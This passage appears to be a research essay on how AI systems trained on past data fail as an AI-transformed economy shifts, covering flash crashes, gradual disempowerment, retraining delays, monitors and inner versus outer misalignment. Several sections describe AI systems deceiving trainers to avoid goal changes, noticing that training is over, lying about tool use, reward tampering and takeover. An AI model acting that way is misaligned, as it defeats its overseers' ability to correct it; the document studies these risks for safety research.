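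An employer may still have good reason to use the same model as everyone else. In another simulation, employers as a group hired the best applicants when they used each company's latest model. Those models were more correlated with one another than randomly selected models, but also more accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 theoretical result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. The same paper notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, so using different models need not always reduce accuracy.

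Shared mistakes also make failures harder to detect. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A company that adds a second model to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than it would expect from the second model's accuracy.

Researchers dispute how much of this agreement counts as "monoculture." *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of it can fall almost to zero, depending on which models and questions researchers include and how they define independence. For instance, if a question has one very tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models may choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For contagion, though, the agreement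 matters more than its cause. Two lending agents that both misjudge a new economy because it is hard to assess will still make the same bad loans, though in that case replacing one with a rival's product would not help.

### August 2007 and May 2010

Failures have already spread among automated traders in financial markets. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares with quantitative models suffered unprecedented losses. They used long/short strategies, buying shares they expected to do well and betting against others.

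The leading explanation is that the funds held similar portfolios. A fund that needed cash would sell the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and buy back the ones it had bet against, which raised theirs. Both moves caused losses for any fund with the same positions, and some of those funds then had to do the same.

Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tested this explanation by simulating the returns of portfolios built on five common measures of a share's value. They found signs that funds began unwinding such portfolios in July and continued until the end of the year. They identified two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the market's open until 1 p.m. on 6 August.

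Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-maker, a trader who earns money by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. The strategy was profitable before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They infer that real market-makers suddenly withdrew their money starting on 8 August, which would have left the funds with fewer buyers. This evidence is indirect because it comes from simulated portfolios.

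Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who spoke at the time of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, nobody would expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe. The past returns used to estimate the standard deviation probably no longer described the market.

The crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) is the official account, by staff of the two US regulators responsible for futures and shares. The trade publication FOW summarised its figures in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. In those minutes, fundamental sellers, including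 the fund manager, sold a net 80,000 contracts, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. These were respectively 13 and 10 times the amounts at the same time of day on the previous three days.

The trouble also spread to other markets. Buy orders for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of that morning's level.

These episodes show that systems pursuing sensible aims can create conditions that others handle badly, and that similar positions can connect firms that never deal with each other directly. Neither episode is evidence of goal misgeneralisation. The funds of 2007 probably sold because they needed to reduce their risk, and the program of 2010 was carrying out a sale that its owner wanted.

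### What stopped them

At 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. Drum (2010) quotes the official finding that prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. The E-Mini then recovered, followed by SPY.

FOW adds that the original program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. So the exchange didn't have to fix or even identify the program that started the trouble. In the branching model, the pause seems to have lowered $R$ while the initial cause was still present. Since this was a single event, it is hard to say how much of the recovery the pause caused.

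The pause covered only one product, and a second crisis in individual shares soon followed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the SEC approved a rule in June that stops trading in a share across all US exchanges for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes.

The 2007 episode had no such turning point. Market-making became profitable again after the worst week, which suggests that buyers and sellers returned, but the funds seem to have kept reducing their positions for months.

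Trading halts work partly because trades pass through a few exchanges, trouble shows up in prices within seconds, and most people can wait five minutes to trade. Electricity grids have breakers that disconnect faulty equipment, though disconnecting one line can overload others. Automated hiring and lending have no exchange that could pause them, and bad decisions may take months to show. A hospital can't stop admitting patients while its software resets, so it would need staff who could take over. This is why Christiano thinks people without automated help would struggle to contain a cascade unless they had made a large and perhaps expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

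### Institutions that stop needing people

Failure can also spread more slowly, without a shock that would trigger a halt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

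If AI systems did most of this work, companies and governments would have less reason to consider what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Every society on record has needed human labour, and Kulveit and colleagues say the influence this gives people is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

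The loss of influence could spread from one institution to another even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for weaker rules, which lets them replace more workers. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness elsewhere. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state just as it was ceasing to need them.

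Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the strikes, political movements and conflicts that have often changed the course of a technology. He also expects people to react to what they think is coming, much as depositors who fear a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology does.

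Resistance is likely, but past resistance may be a poor guide to how well it would work. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to weaken, and they argue that those who refuse to replace people will lose out to competitors who do.

A second reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and could have AI systems invest for them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to stop a process about to disempower them, and honest AI advisers could warn them. On this view, the likely result is either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The reply guesses that either of these is about ten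 times as likely as everyone losing power to AI systems that do what they should.

It also describes a version of the scenario that its author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that don't seek power but are not quite honest or loyal. Firms that use these systems outcompete those that don't, and people gradually adopt beliefs that justify the arrangement. This might not happen if millions of capable AI systems working on alignment either solved the remaining problems or turned out to be sabotaging the work.

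Part of the disagreement is over what it means for an AI system to do what its user wants. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter argued that well-aligned assistants would prevent the problem, because people who saw a disaster coming would ask how to avoid it. Another pointed out that people's wishes often conflict. Someone may want a secure future but also not want to think about it, and an assistant that respects the second wish could leave that person badly off without disobeying. One of the paper's authors added that gradual disempowerment might also make a sudden AI takeover more likely.

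## Whether retraining and caution can keep pace

The argument's fourth premise is that corrections come too late. Companies correct their systems, usually by retraining them on newer data, and can design them to act cautiously when conditions look unfamiliar. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the world changes and how long a company takes to notice the change.

### A model of the delay

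Suppose a bank's lending agent has learned a goal that leads to the right decisions under the conditions its training data describe. As the economy changes, the learned goal and the intended goal lead to different decisions on a share of applications that rises by $v$ percentage points a month. The bank retrains the agent every $\tau$ months. At each retraining, the newest usable data are $\delta$ months old, because it takes time to learn which borrowers repay.

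Assume for now that retraining works perfectly, so that the agent again makes the right decisions for the conditions in the data. Those conditions are already $\delta$ months out of date, so the disagreement starts at $v\delta$. It then grows steadily for $\tau$ months until the next retraining, which gives

$$\text{mean disagreement} = v\left(\delta + \frac{\tau}{2}\right), \qquad \text{peak disagreement} = v(\delta + \tau).$$

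| Change per month ($v$) | Retraining interval ($\tau$) | Data delay ($\delta$) | Mean | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 months | 3 months | 12 points | 18 points |
| 2 points | continuous | 3 months | 6 points | 6 points |
| 4 points | 6 months | 3 months | 24 points | 36 points |
| 4 points | continuous | 3 months | 12 points | 12 points |
| 2 points | 6 months | 12 months | 30 points | 36 points |

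If the economy starts to change twice as fast, the mean rises from 12 to 24 points. Even continuous retraining would only bring it back to 12, because the data would still be three months old.

More computing power shortens $\tau$ but not $\delta$, because nobody knows whether a borrower will fully repay a two-year loan until two years have passed. The bank could look at an earlier sign, such as a missed first payment, but that would be another proxy, and the changing economy might make it unreliable too. The delay is also longer if the bank trains on more than the latest cases, because data spread evenly over a year are on average six months older than the newest data.

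### Assumptions that favour retraining

The most important assumption behind retraining is that the feedback stays correct. If radiologists mostly confirm what an AI suggests, for example, even frequent retraining on their labels could preserve the AI's mistakes.

The model also assumes that harm is reversible, so that the bank can still learn from a bad month. In Tree Gridworld, once the forest could no longer grow back, the agent had nothing left to learn from. Suppose that the bank would fail if its agent ever misjudged more than 15% of applications. It would then fail despite a mean of 12 points, because the peak is 18. The bank would have to retrain every four and a half months to keep the peak at 15. If $v$ were 4, it would have to retrain about every three weeks, and if $v$ were above 5, no schedule would be frequent enough.

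A third assumption is that retraining doesn't itself speed up the change. The convergence theorem for performative prediction guarantees that repeated retraining will converge to a stable model, but only if the world responds weakly enough to each new model.

Retraining may not fully replace the old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them for equally long to find a different object. When given a choice between two objects after training, many agents still favoured features of the first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent retrained from red crosses to black crosses might learn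 little about black.

The second-round mazes in these experiments contained only the new object, so an agent lost nothing by still valuing the old one. A bank could have the same problem if its new data included few cases where the old habit led to a bad loan.

Incomplete retraining is easy to add to the model. Suppose that each round removes only a fraction $f$ of the disagreement that perfect retraining would remove. The leftover disagreement accumulates until each round removes as much as has built up since the last one, which happens when the leftover is

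$$\frac{1-f}{f}\,v\tau.$$

With $f = 0.5$ and the original numbers, this adds 12 points, so the mean doubles to 24 and the peak rises to 30. With $f = 0.8$ it adds only 3. Brown and Young studied toy mazes, so we can't infer $f$ for a commercial system from their results.

### Varied training

Other remedies try to lower $v$ by making a system less sensitive to change. The simplest is to train it under more varied conditions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learning from human feedback, named this and deferring to a human operator as two fallbacks for unfamiliar situations. It said a principled solution was unclear.

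Varied training can work very well when developers know what to vary. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough, though some other games needed about 10%.

An economy has thousands of background conditions, and just 20 conditions with two possible values each can combine in more than a million ways. Training wouldn't need to include every combination, but developers would have to guess which conditions matter, and they are most likely to miss the ones nobody has ever seen change.

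### Training for the worst case

Instead of guessing, developers can have an algorithm search for situations in which the agent's regret is high, meaning that its reward falls far short of the best possible. Ordinary training tries to do well on average over a fixed set of situations. Minimax regret training tries to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

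where $\Lambda$ is a distribution over situations and $G$ is the regret. An adversary picks the situations that make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent trains on those.

The purchasing agent that relied on reviews chose the wrong supplier in 5 of 100 training pairs, so its average regret was 0.05. But its worst-case regret was 1, because in each of those five pairs it earned nothing when it could have earned a full point. An adversary would keep showing it such pairs until it stopped relying on reviews.

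Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its reward in deployment will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever mixture of the modelled situations occurs there. An agent that can tell which situation it is in could in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore falls short of the best possible reward by at most $\varepsilon$ in each situation, and so in any mixture of them.

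In practice, the adversary is an imperfect search program. The simpler version tested stores and replays the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score. A more advanced version also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner, all the worst-case methods succeeded when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1% of training levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When the researchers gave the advanced version the true best score for each level, it succeeded in all three gridworlds even if only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

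Without that help, the method has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far. This failed in a version of Keys and Chests where high scores were hard to get by chance on levels with few chests. The program therefore underestimated the agent's regret on the levels that mattered, and the advanced version did worse than ordinary training. The methods also could not help when no training level separated the goals and the random changes could not create one.

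Both weaknesses would be serious for a lending agent. The guarantee covers only situations that the designers' simulator can produce, and a bank doesn't know the best possible return in an economy that doesn't exist yet. The reward must also be right in the strange cases that the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also warn, citing earlier work, that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse.

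### Asking for help

An agent could also go ahead in familiar cases and ask a person about unfamiliar ones. This doesn't require anyone to predict the change, but the agent has to notice it.

Trinh and colleagues tested the idea in CoinRun, with a second agent, trained on randomly placed coins, as the expert. The original agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next move, and the researchers tried five ways of measuring that uncertainty. The agent did better with each of the five than with no help. But it usually asked only after it had run past the coin and found none at the far wall.

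The researchers then tried a program that looks for unusual images, either in the raw picture or in the agent's internal representation. This worked somewhat better, but no better than asking at random. Random requests probably did well because some came early in the level, before the agent had made its mistake. A controller trained on the new levels asked at much better moments, so large improvements are possible in principle, but outside the laboratory nobody can train a system on future economic conditions in advance.

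A larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. It tested 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19, a controller trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better than the best realistic method.

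Mathematical research on asking for help is also relevant, especially when harm can't be undone. In most theories of learning, an agent is judged by its average performance, but small risks of an irreparable mistake accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding it through 1,000 decisions.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures an agent's success by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. It proves that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one.

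Their positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class simple enough to learn, and that what the mentor does in one case is fairly safe in similar cases. The agent can then ask for help less and less often, while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. The number of questions still grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If it grew with the square root of the number of decisions, for example, an agent would ask about 100 questions in its first 10,000 decisions and about 1,000 in its first million.

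The assumption that a mentor's policy stays fixed is hard to meet in a changing economy. If salaries stopped predicting repayment, an experienced loan officer would treat the same application differently, and the officer's earlier answers to the agent would go out of date. The officer's policy might still be fixed if we counted the state of the economy as part of each case. But new economic conditions would then keep making the cases unfamiliar, and the agent would have to keep asking the officer.

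### Keeping several goals open

An agent that keeps every goal consistent with its training can ask for guidance when those goals call for different actions, while an agent that has learned only one goal may see no reason to ask. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed an early version of this idea. Its agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. When it meets something new, such as a different type of terrain, it avoids plans that would be bad under some plausible interpretation of that reward.

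*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to the moved coin, using a method owned by the company Aligned AI. After normal training, the agent explored the beginnings of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward. The method compared these levels with the agent's training and produced two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. The agent could then pursue the average of the two, or show a person a picture representing each goal so that the person could choose the correct one.

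| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of the two goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

One answer from a person therefore made a clear difference, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The test also favoured the method, because the agent had already seen the new conditions and one of its two candidate goals was right. If all the candidates had been wrong in the same way, they would have agreed and the agent would have had no reason to ask. The method is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

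When an AI system defers to a person, it asks questions in cases where it might otherwise make mistakes, and these cases become more common as the world changes. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps two candidate goals, "choose better reviews" and "choose better delivery records", and asks a person whenever they conflict. It would have asked about 5 of every 100 orders in training, but would ask about 45 of every 100 after sellers start using agents to write reviews.

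### Monitoring

Developers can also leave the system as it is and use a second model to monitor it for bad behaviour. But the monitor also depends on its training data, so the same change in conditions could make it less reliable.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well monitors catch kinds of failure they weren't trained on. Commercial monitors have been trained on huge collections of known failures, so the researchers trained their own and left seven kinds out of the training data, including extreme flattery, scheming and lying about the use of software tools. In one example, every use of a tool in the training data had succeeded and was harmless. When a tool failed in the test and the chatbot claimed that it had worked, the monitor did not flag the claim.

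The researchers then added detectors that check only whether a conversation looks unlike the training data. Adding two of these detectors raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a monitor 20 times the size. The combined system still missed more than half of the failures.

Novelty detectors also raise false alarms, because most unusual conversations are harmless. Feng and colleagues suggest adding the harmless ones to the training data so that they no longer look unusual. This works if unusual cases are rare and stop appearing. If the economy keeps changing, much of what the detector checks will be new, and people will have to sort through the alarms before retraining it, so the data delay will apply to the monitor as well.

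### Releasing a system in stages

Companies often release software to a small share of users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Releasing an AI system this way limits the damage from a bad goal and tests the system under real conditions instead of simulated ones.

Small trials are much less informative about changes that many systems cause together, such as the rise in margins at petrol stations. One of five hundred banks could run a careful trial for a year without noticeably changing the economy.

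Each stage also takes time. If outcomes take three months to appear, four stages take at least a year. With $v = 2$, the learned and intended goals could by then disagree on 24% more applications than when the trial began, so the reassuring results from the first stage would be out of date.

But staged release, unlike retraining, can lower $v$ for everyone if many companies expand slowly, because the economy itself then changes more slowly. A single company gets little of this benefit because its own restraint barely slows the economy. It may also lose customers to competitors that expand faster, so companies would probably need a shared rule.

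### Remedies across a whole economy

Most of these remedies look better in a single company than in an economy full of AI systems, partly because developers of a single system can sometimes use data from a place where the change has already happened. A bank in one country, for example, might learn from another country where AI has already taken over much office work. If the change is happening everywhere at once, no such data exists. Simulations can help, but a simulator built from people's current behaviour is open to the Lucas critique, because people will behave differently once the systems around them change.

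Human helpers are also scarce. Suppose each agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and a supervisor can answer 100 questions a day. If agents ask about 1% of decisions, one supervisor can look after ten agents. If they ask about 12%, each agent needs more than one supervisor, and automating the work has saved little. An economic shock would make many agents ask at the same time. Like the agents' training, the supervisors' knowledge would come from the economy before the shock, and they might have had less practice since the agents took over the routine cases.

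The usual answer to imperfect safeguards is to combine them, which works best when they fail in different circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate. Between these extremes, the result depends mostly on shared causes. If a change that would defeat all ten has a 2% chance of happening, adding more safeguards of the same kind can't bring the risk below 2%.

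Dung and Mai then judged which of seven general weaknesses affect each of seven alignment techniques. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods, including learning from human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system generalised badly from its alignment training. Dung and Mai call these judgements exploratory, and they left out monitoring and methods designed for distribution shift.

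The remedies described here are still likely to share some failures, because asking for help, comparing candidate goals and detecting novelty all require some part of the system to register the feature that has changed. If the CoinRun agent didn't represent the coin, for example, any safeguard that relied on its view of the game would probably miss the moved coin, however many such safeguards the developers added. A human supervisor or a program that looks at the raw image would be a more independent check.

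### How fast the economy might change

The case for rapid change starts with how easy software is to copy. Training a new generation of workers takes years, but a company can run a thousand more copies of an agent as soon as it has the computers. If AI systems could also do most of the research that improves AI, each advance might speed up the next. People who take this view sometimes predict "explosive growth", usually meaning that output would grow by about 30% a year. At that rate an economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth, and it would be about two-thirds larger by the time a two-year loan came due.

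Sceptics reply that a capable model doesn't reorganise a company by itself. Firms have to connect it to their records, change who does what, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. Some work also depends on buildings and machines that take years to replace. If the slowest tasks limit total output, automating the others brings less growth than you would expect from their number. The partial adoption at petrol stations and in Polish clinics is consistent with this argument, although it can't show how long the delays will last.

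However, growth in output is only a rough guide to $v$. An economy could double in size while salaries still predicted repayment as well as before, or it could barely grow while a particular signal became useless. On Freelancer.com, tailored letters stopped predicting good work little more than a year after the platform introduced a writing tool, even though the tool produced only about a sixth of the letters. The relationship that a particular system relies on can therefore change quickly even when a country adopts AI slowly.

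Change may also come in jumps. If thousands of firms use the same supplier's model, an update could change how all of them behave at once. In the lag model, a jump affects decisions until the first retraining on data from after the jump. This takes $\delta + \tau/2$ months on average and $\delta + \tau$ at most, or six and nine months with the original numbers.

The harm done in those months depends on the kind of decision. An employer whose agent overvalues tailored letters might make poor hires for half a year and then correct the agent. A bank whose agent misjudges thirty-year mortgages could issue bad loans for several years before defaults revealed the mistake, and it would still hold those loans after retraining the agent.

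## Wrong goal or wrong specification

If a bank's agent leaves it holding bad thirty-year mortgages, the agent may have learned the wrong goal from sound feedback, or the bank may have been rewarding the wrong thing all along. The fifth step of the argument is that learning the wrong goal becomes the dominant failure in the long run. The four premises don't establish this on their own, because they describe only one kind of failure and don't compare it with the others.

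### Four meanings of "dominant"

The claim could mean that goal misgeneralisation is the most frequent failure, does the most harm, is most often a necessary cause of harm, or is the most valuable failure to fix.

A problem that does less harm can still be the better one to work on, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a country's AI systems fail 1,000 times in a year. In 900 cases a system has learned a wrong goal (misgeneralisation), at an average cost of $10,000. In the other 100 the designers rewarded the wrong thing (misspecification), at an average cost of $1 million. Misgeneralisation is nine times as frequent, but it costs $9 million in total, compared with $100 million for misspecification. If a research budget could prevent either half of the misgeneralisation failures, saving $4.5 million, or 1% of the misspecification failures, saving $1 million, it would be better spent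 on misgeneralisation.

Necessary causes are harder to count because a single failure can depend on both faults. If 60 of the 100 expensive failures also required the system to generalise badly, fixing either fault would have prevented those 60.

Failures can be frequent without being harmful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goal is wrong, so it counts as misaligned, but that alone is no reason to expect a catastrophe. Small failures can still add up. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that researchers concentrate on abrupt disasters and often neglect series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually cross critical thresholds.

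### Would the original feedback have penalised it?

One way to tell the two faults apart is to apply the designers' training feedback procedure to what the system does in the changed world. If the procedure would have penalised the behaviour, the fault is goal misgeneralisation; otherwise it is misspecification. Ngo proposes essentially this test in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, after setting aside systems that have simply become incompetent.

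The purchasing agent that trusts reviews looks like a clear case of misgeneralisation, because it earned a point only when goods arrived as promised. It would earn nothing for choosing a well-reviewed supplier that fails to deliver. But suppose the company had awarded points based on delivery notices from the suppliers' software, without checking its warehouse. If unreliable suppliers started sending false notices, the original procedure would reward the agent for choosing them, and the same purchases would count as misspecification.

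The news recommender, by contrast, is a case of misspecification, because its score rises after it drives away unpredictable readers. This assumes that the designers would test it on whoever still visits the site. If they tested it on the readers it started with, driving half of them away would not raise its score.

In Tree Gridworld, whether the goal or the specification was wrong depends on the time horizon. The agent earned a point for every tree it felled, including the last. With one tree standing, it could have left that tree alone and felled only new ones, which would have earned about 87 points over the next 1,000 steps. Felling the last tree earned one point and then almost certainly nothing for the rest of that time. Felling it therefore scores badly if the specification is "as many trees as possible over the long run", but well if the specification is "a point for the next tree".

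Finally, suppose an agent runs a firm and its reward is the firm's reported profit. In its training data, firms made money mostly by selling things that customers wanted. Later it finds that misleading customers is more profitable. Profit rises, so this is misspecification. But perhaps the directors also reviewed the agent's decisions and would have punished fraud. The classification then depends on whether we assume the directors see only the reports they would actually receive or know everything the agent did.

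Large changes make the test harder to apply, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the old procedure to the new conditions. For example, sellers' agents might start renegotiating delivery dates every hour, so that goods always arrive by the latest agreed date. The company gave reward when goods arrived "as promised", but it never had to decide whether that meant by the original date or the latest one.

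### Why researchers classify the same case differently

Researchers disagree about which cases count as outer misalignment (misspecification) and which as inner misalignment (goal misgeneralisation). In one example, a system proposes code changes and earns a reward whenever a human programmer accepts one. During training, the programmers accept only useful changes. After release, the system imprisons people and forces them to accept useless ones all day.

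In an informal quiz of more than ten full-time alignment researchers, a majority called this outer misalignment. In a second version of the story, the system had been planning this during training and had written useful changes only to win people's trust. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment, although it is the same story with more detail.

Two definitions that usually agree give different results for this story. By the usual definition, the system misgeneralised, because the programmers' feedback during training was correct. But if the original procedure was "reward every accepted change", it would also reward the behaviour in the new world, so the failure is misspecification under the counterfactual test.

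| | Original procedure would penalise the behaviour | Original procedure would approve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training feedback was correct** | Misgeneralisation | Disputed |
| **Training feedback was wrong** | Disputed | Misspecification |

Mass deployment could create many cases where the training feedback was correct but the same feedback procedure would now approve bad behaviour. The change that makes a learned goal harmful may also make the feedback unreliable, as when suppliers start sending false delivery notices. Whether the fifth step is true therefore depends partly on how we label these cases.

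A stricter definition of correct feedback again changes which cases count as misspecification. If feedback should reward only good work done for good reasons, the programmers were wrong to accept changes from a system that was plotting against them, so the second version of the story becomes one of those cases.

Another approach is to classify the failure by which learned part went wrong. Some developers train a separate value function, which estimates how good an outcome is, and have the system pursue outcomes with high estimates. If a change in the world makes those estimates wrong, some researchers call it an outer failure because the objective is now wrong. If developers train the agent's behaviour directly and the same change leads it to pursue the wrong goal, these researchers call it an inner failure. A company's purchasing agent could therefore choose the same bad suppliers under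 either design, but the failure would be classified differently.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests deciding in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. We would expect a narrow system to learn its job without a reward designed to stop it from kidnapping people. For a general system that could kidnap someone, designers might reasonably treat preventing this as part of the specification.

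Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that delivers its reward, is particularly hard to classify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats it as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation, while Ngo puts it in a separate category. *Cheat sheet of AI x risk* reports that DeepMind classified a scenario by Cohen as specification gaming, but considers the scenario closer to goal misgeneralisation.

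A deeper problem with the counterfactual test is that it relies on a reward nobody gave, which can't have influenced what the system learned. Two companies could train identical agents on identical data, and the test might classify the agents' faults differently because the companies would have responded differently to a case neither had encountered.

Ngo instead asks what caused the misbehaviour. If correcting a few training rewards would have prevented it, the rewards are mainly at fault. If the system would have misbehaved despite large changes to the rewards, its inductive biases are mainly at fault. This test doesn't rely on imagined feedback, but rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a system does, and there is no obvious point at which one becomes the main cause.

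Some researchers would therefore drop the distinction as a way to classify failures. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the alignment problem as a mismatch between what designers want and the proxy they train on, and proposes reducing it to a problem of generalisation. Alex Turner objects to using the distinction even as a plan. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), he argues that writing down what we want and then making a system care only about that adds difficulties that developers may not need to face.

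The distinction still helps a company choose a fix. The company has to improve how it judges results if the agent's feedback is wrong, but can train the agent on more varied cases if the feedback is right.

### The case for misgeneralisation

Even in a very different economy, many companies would still learn whether goods arrived and whether borrowers repaid. In such cases, a goal that an AI system learned from the old data becomes wrong even though the feedback is still correct.

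Ngo also expects incorrect rewards to cause most failures in conditions close to training, and inductive biases to cause most in very different conditions. If AI moves the economy far from the training data, this would make misgeneralisation a more likely cause of failure. A system that can do many tasks can also extend its goals to a new task in many ways, and its developers have little control over which it adopts.

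A small error in an agent's goal can cause severe misalignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this for agents that place even slight value on a means to their goal for its own sake, as well as on the goal itself. The misalignment can occur in environments where the agent can't often reach highly rewarded states but can often reach other states that are useful for later success and earn much less reward than average.

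Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each building it completes, and each building takes 100 days and one permit. The agent could instead obtain a new permit every day, which earns nothing. If it mistakenly values each permit at 0.02 points, it will value a building and its permit at 1.02 points, and 100 days of collecting permits at 2 points. It will therefore collect permits and never build anything, although its error about each permit is only 2% of the value of a building.

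A wrong goal may do more harm in a more capable system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. Improving the first model should reduce incompetent mistakes. But if the second is biased, improving the first also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

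A wrong goal is most harmful when it leads the system to deceive its trainers. A system that has a wrong long-term goal and knows it is in training has a reason to earn high reward, because high reward makes people more likely to deploy it and training less likely to change its goal. Correct feedback would then reinforce the wrong goal, and the system might act on that goal only after release.

To do this, a system has to recognise when conditions have changed. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether various news articles could have been in its pretraining data, and it classified them all correctly. It could use clues such as a person having a new job. An economy transformed by AI would contain many such clues, from which a deceptive system could infer that its training was over. The experiment tested only whether GPT-4 could notice the difference, not whether it would behave worse as a result.

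One objection is that many future systems will keep learning after release. If a purchasing agent earns nothing from bad suppliers, it should learn from that feedback to stop choosing them. Feedback works less well if a mistake is irreversible or the agent avoids the situations that would correct it. An agent that never tries suppliers with poor reviews won't learn that some are reliable. Ngo adds that punishment may leave a system's goals unchanged while teaching it that people catch a certain kind of misbehaviour.

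### The case for misspecification

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a failure that doesn't require systems to misgeneralise. Some goals are easier to measure over a short period than others. You can try many messages to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and see which ones work, but there is no similar result to check if you want to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her. Reducing reported crime is likewise easier to measure than preventing crime, and reducing someone's uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing their knowledge. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and other goals, because it can search through far more strategies for achieving whatever people can measure.

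Christiano thinks that society would use this power through proxies, which would eventually stop tracking what people wanted:

- Companies would pursue profit, at first by serving customers but eventually mostly by manipulating them, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
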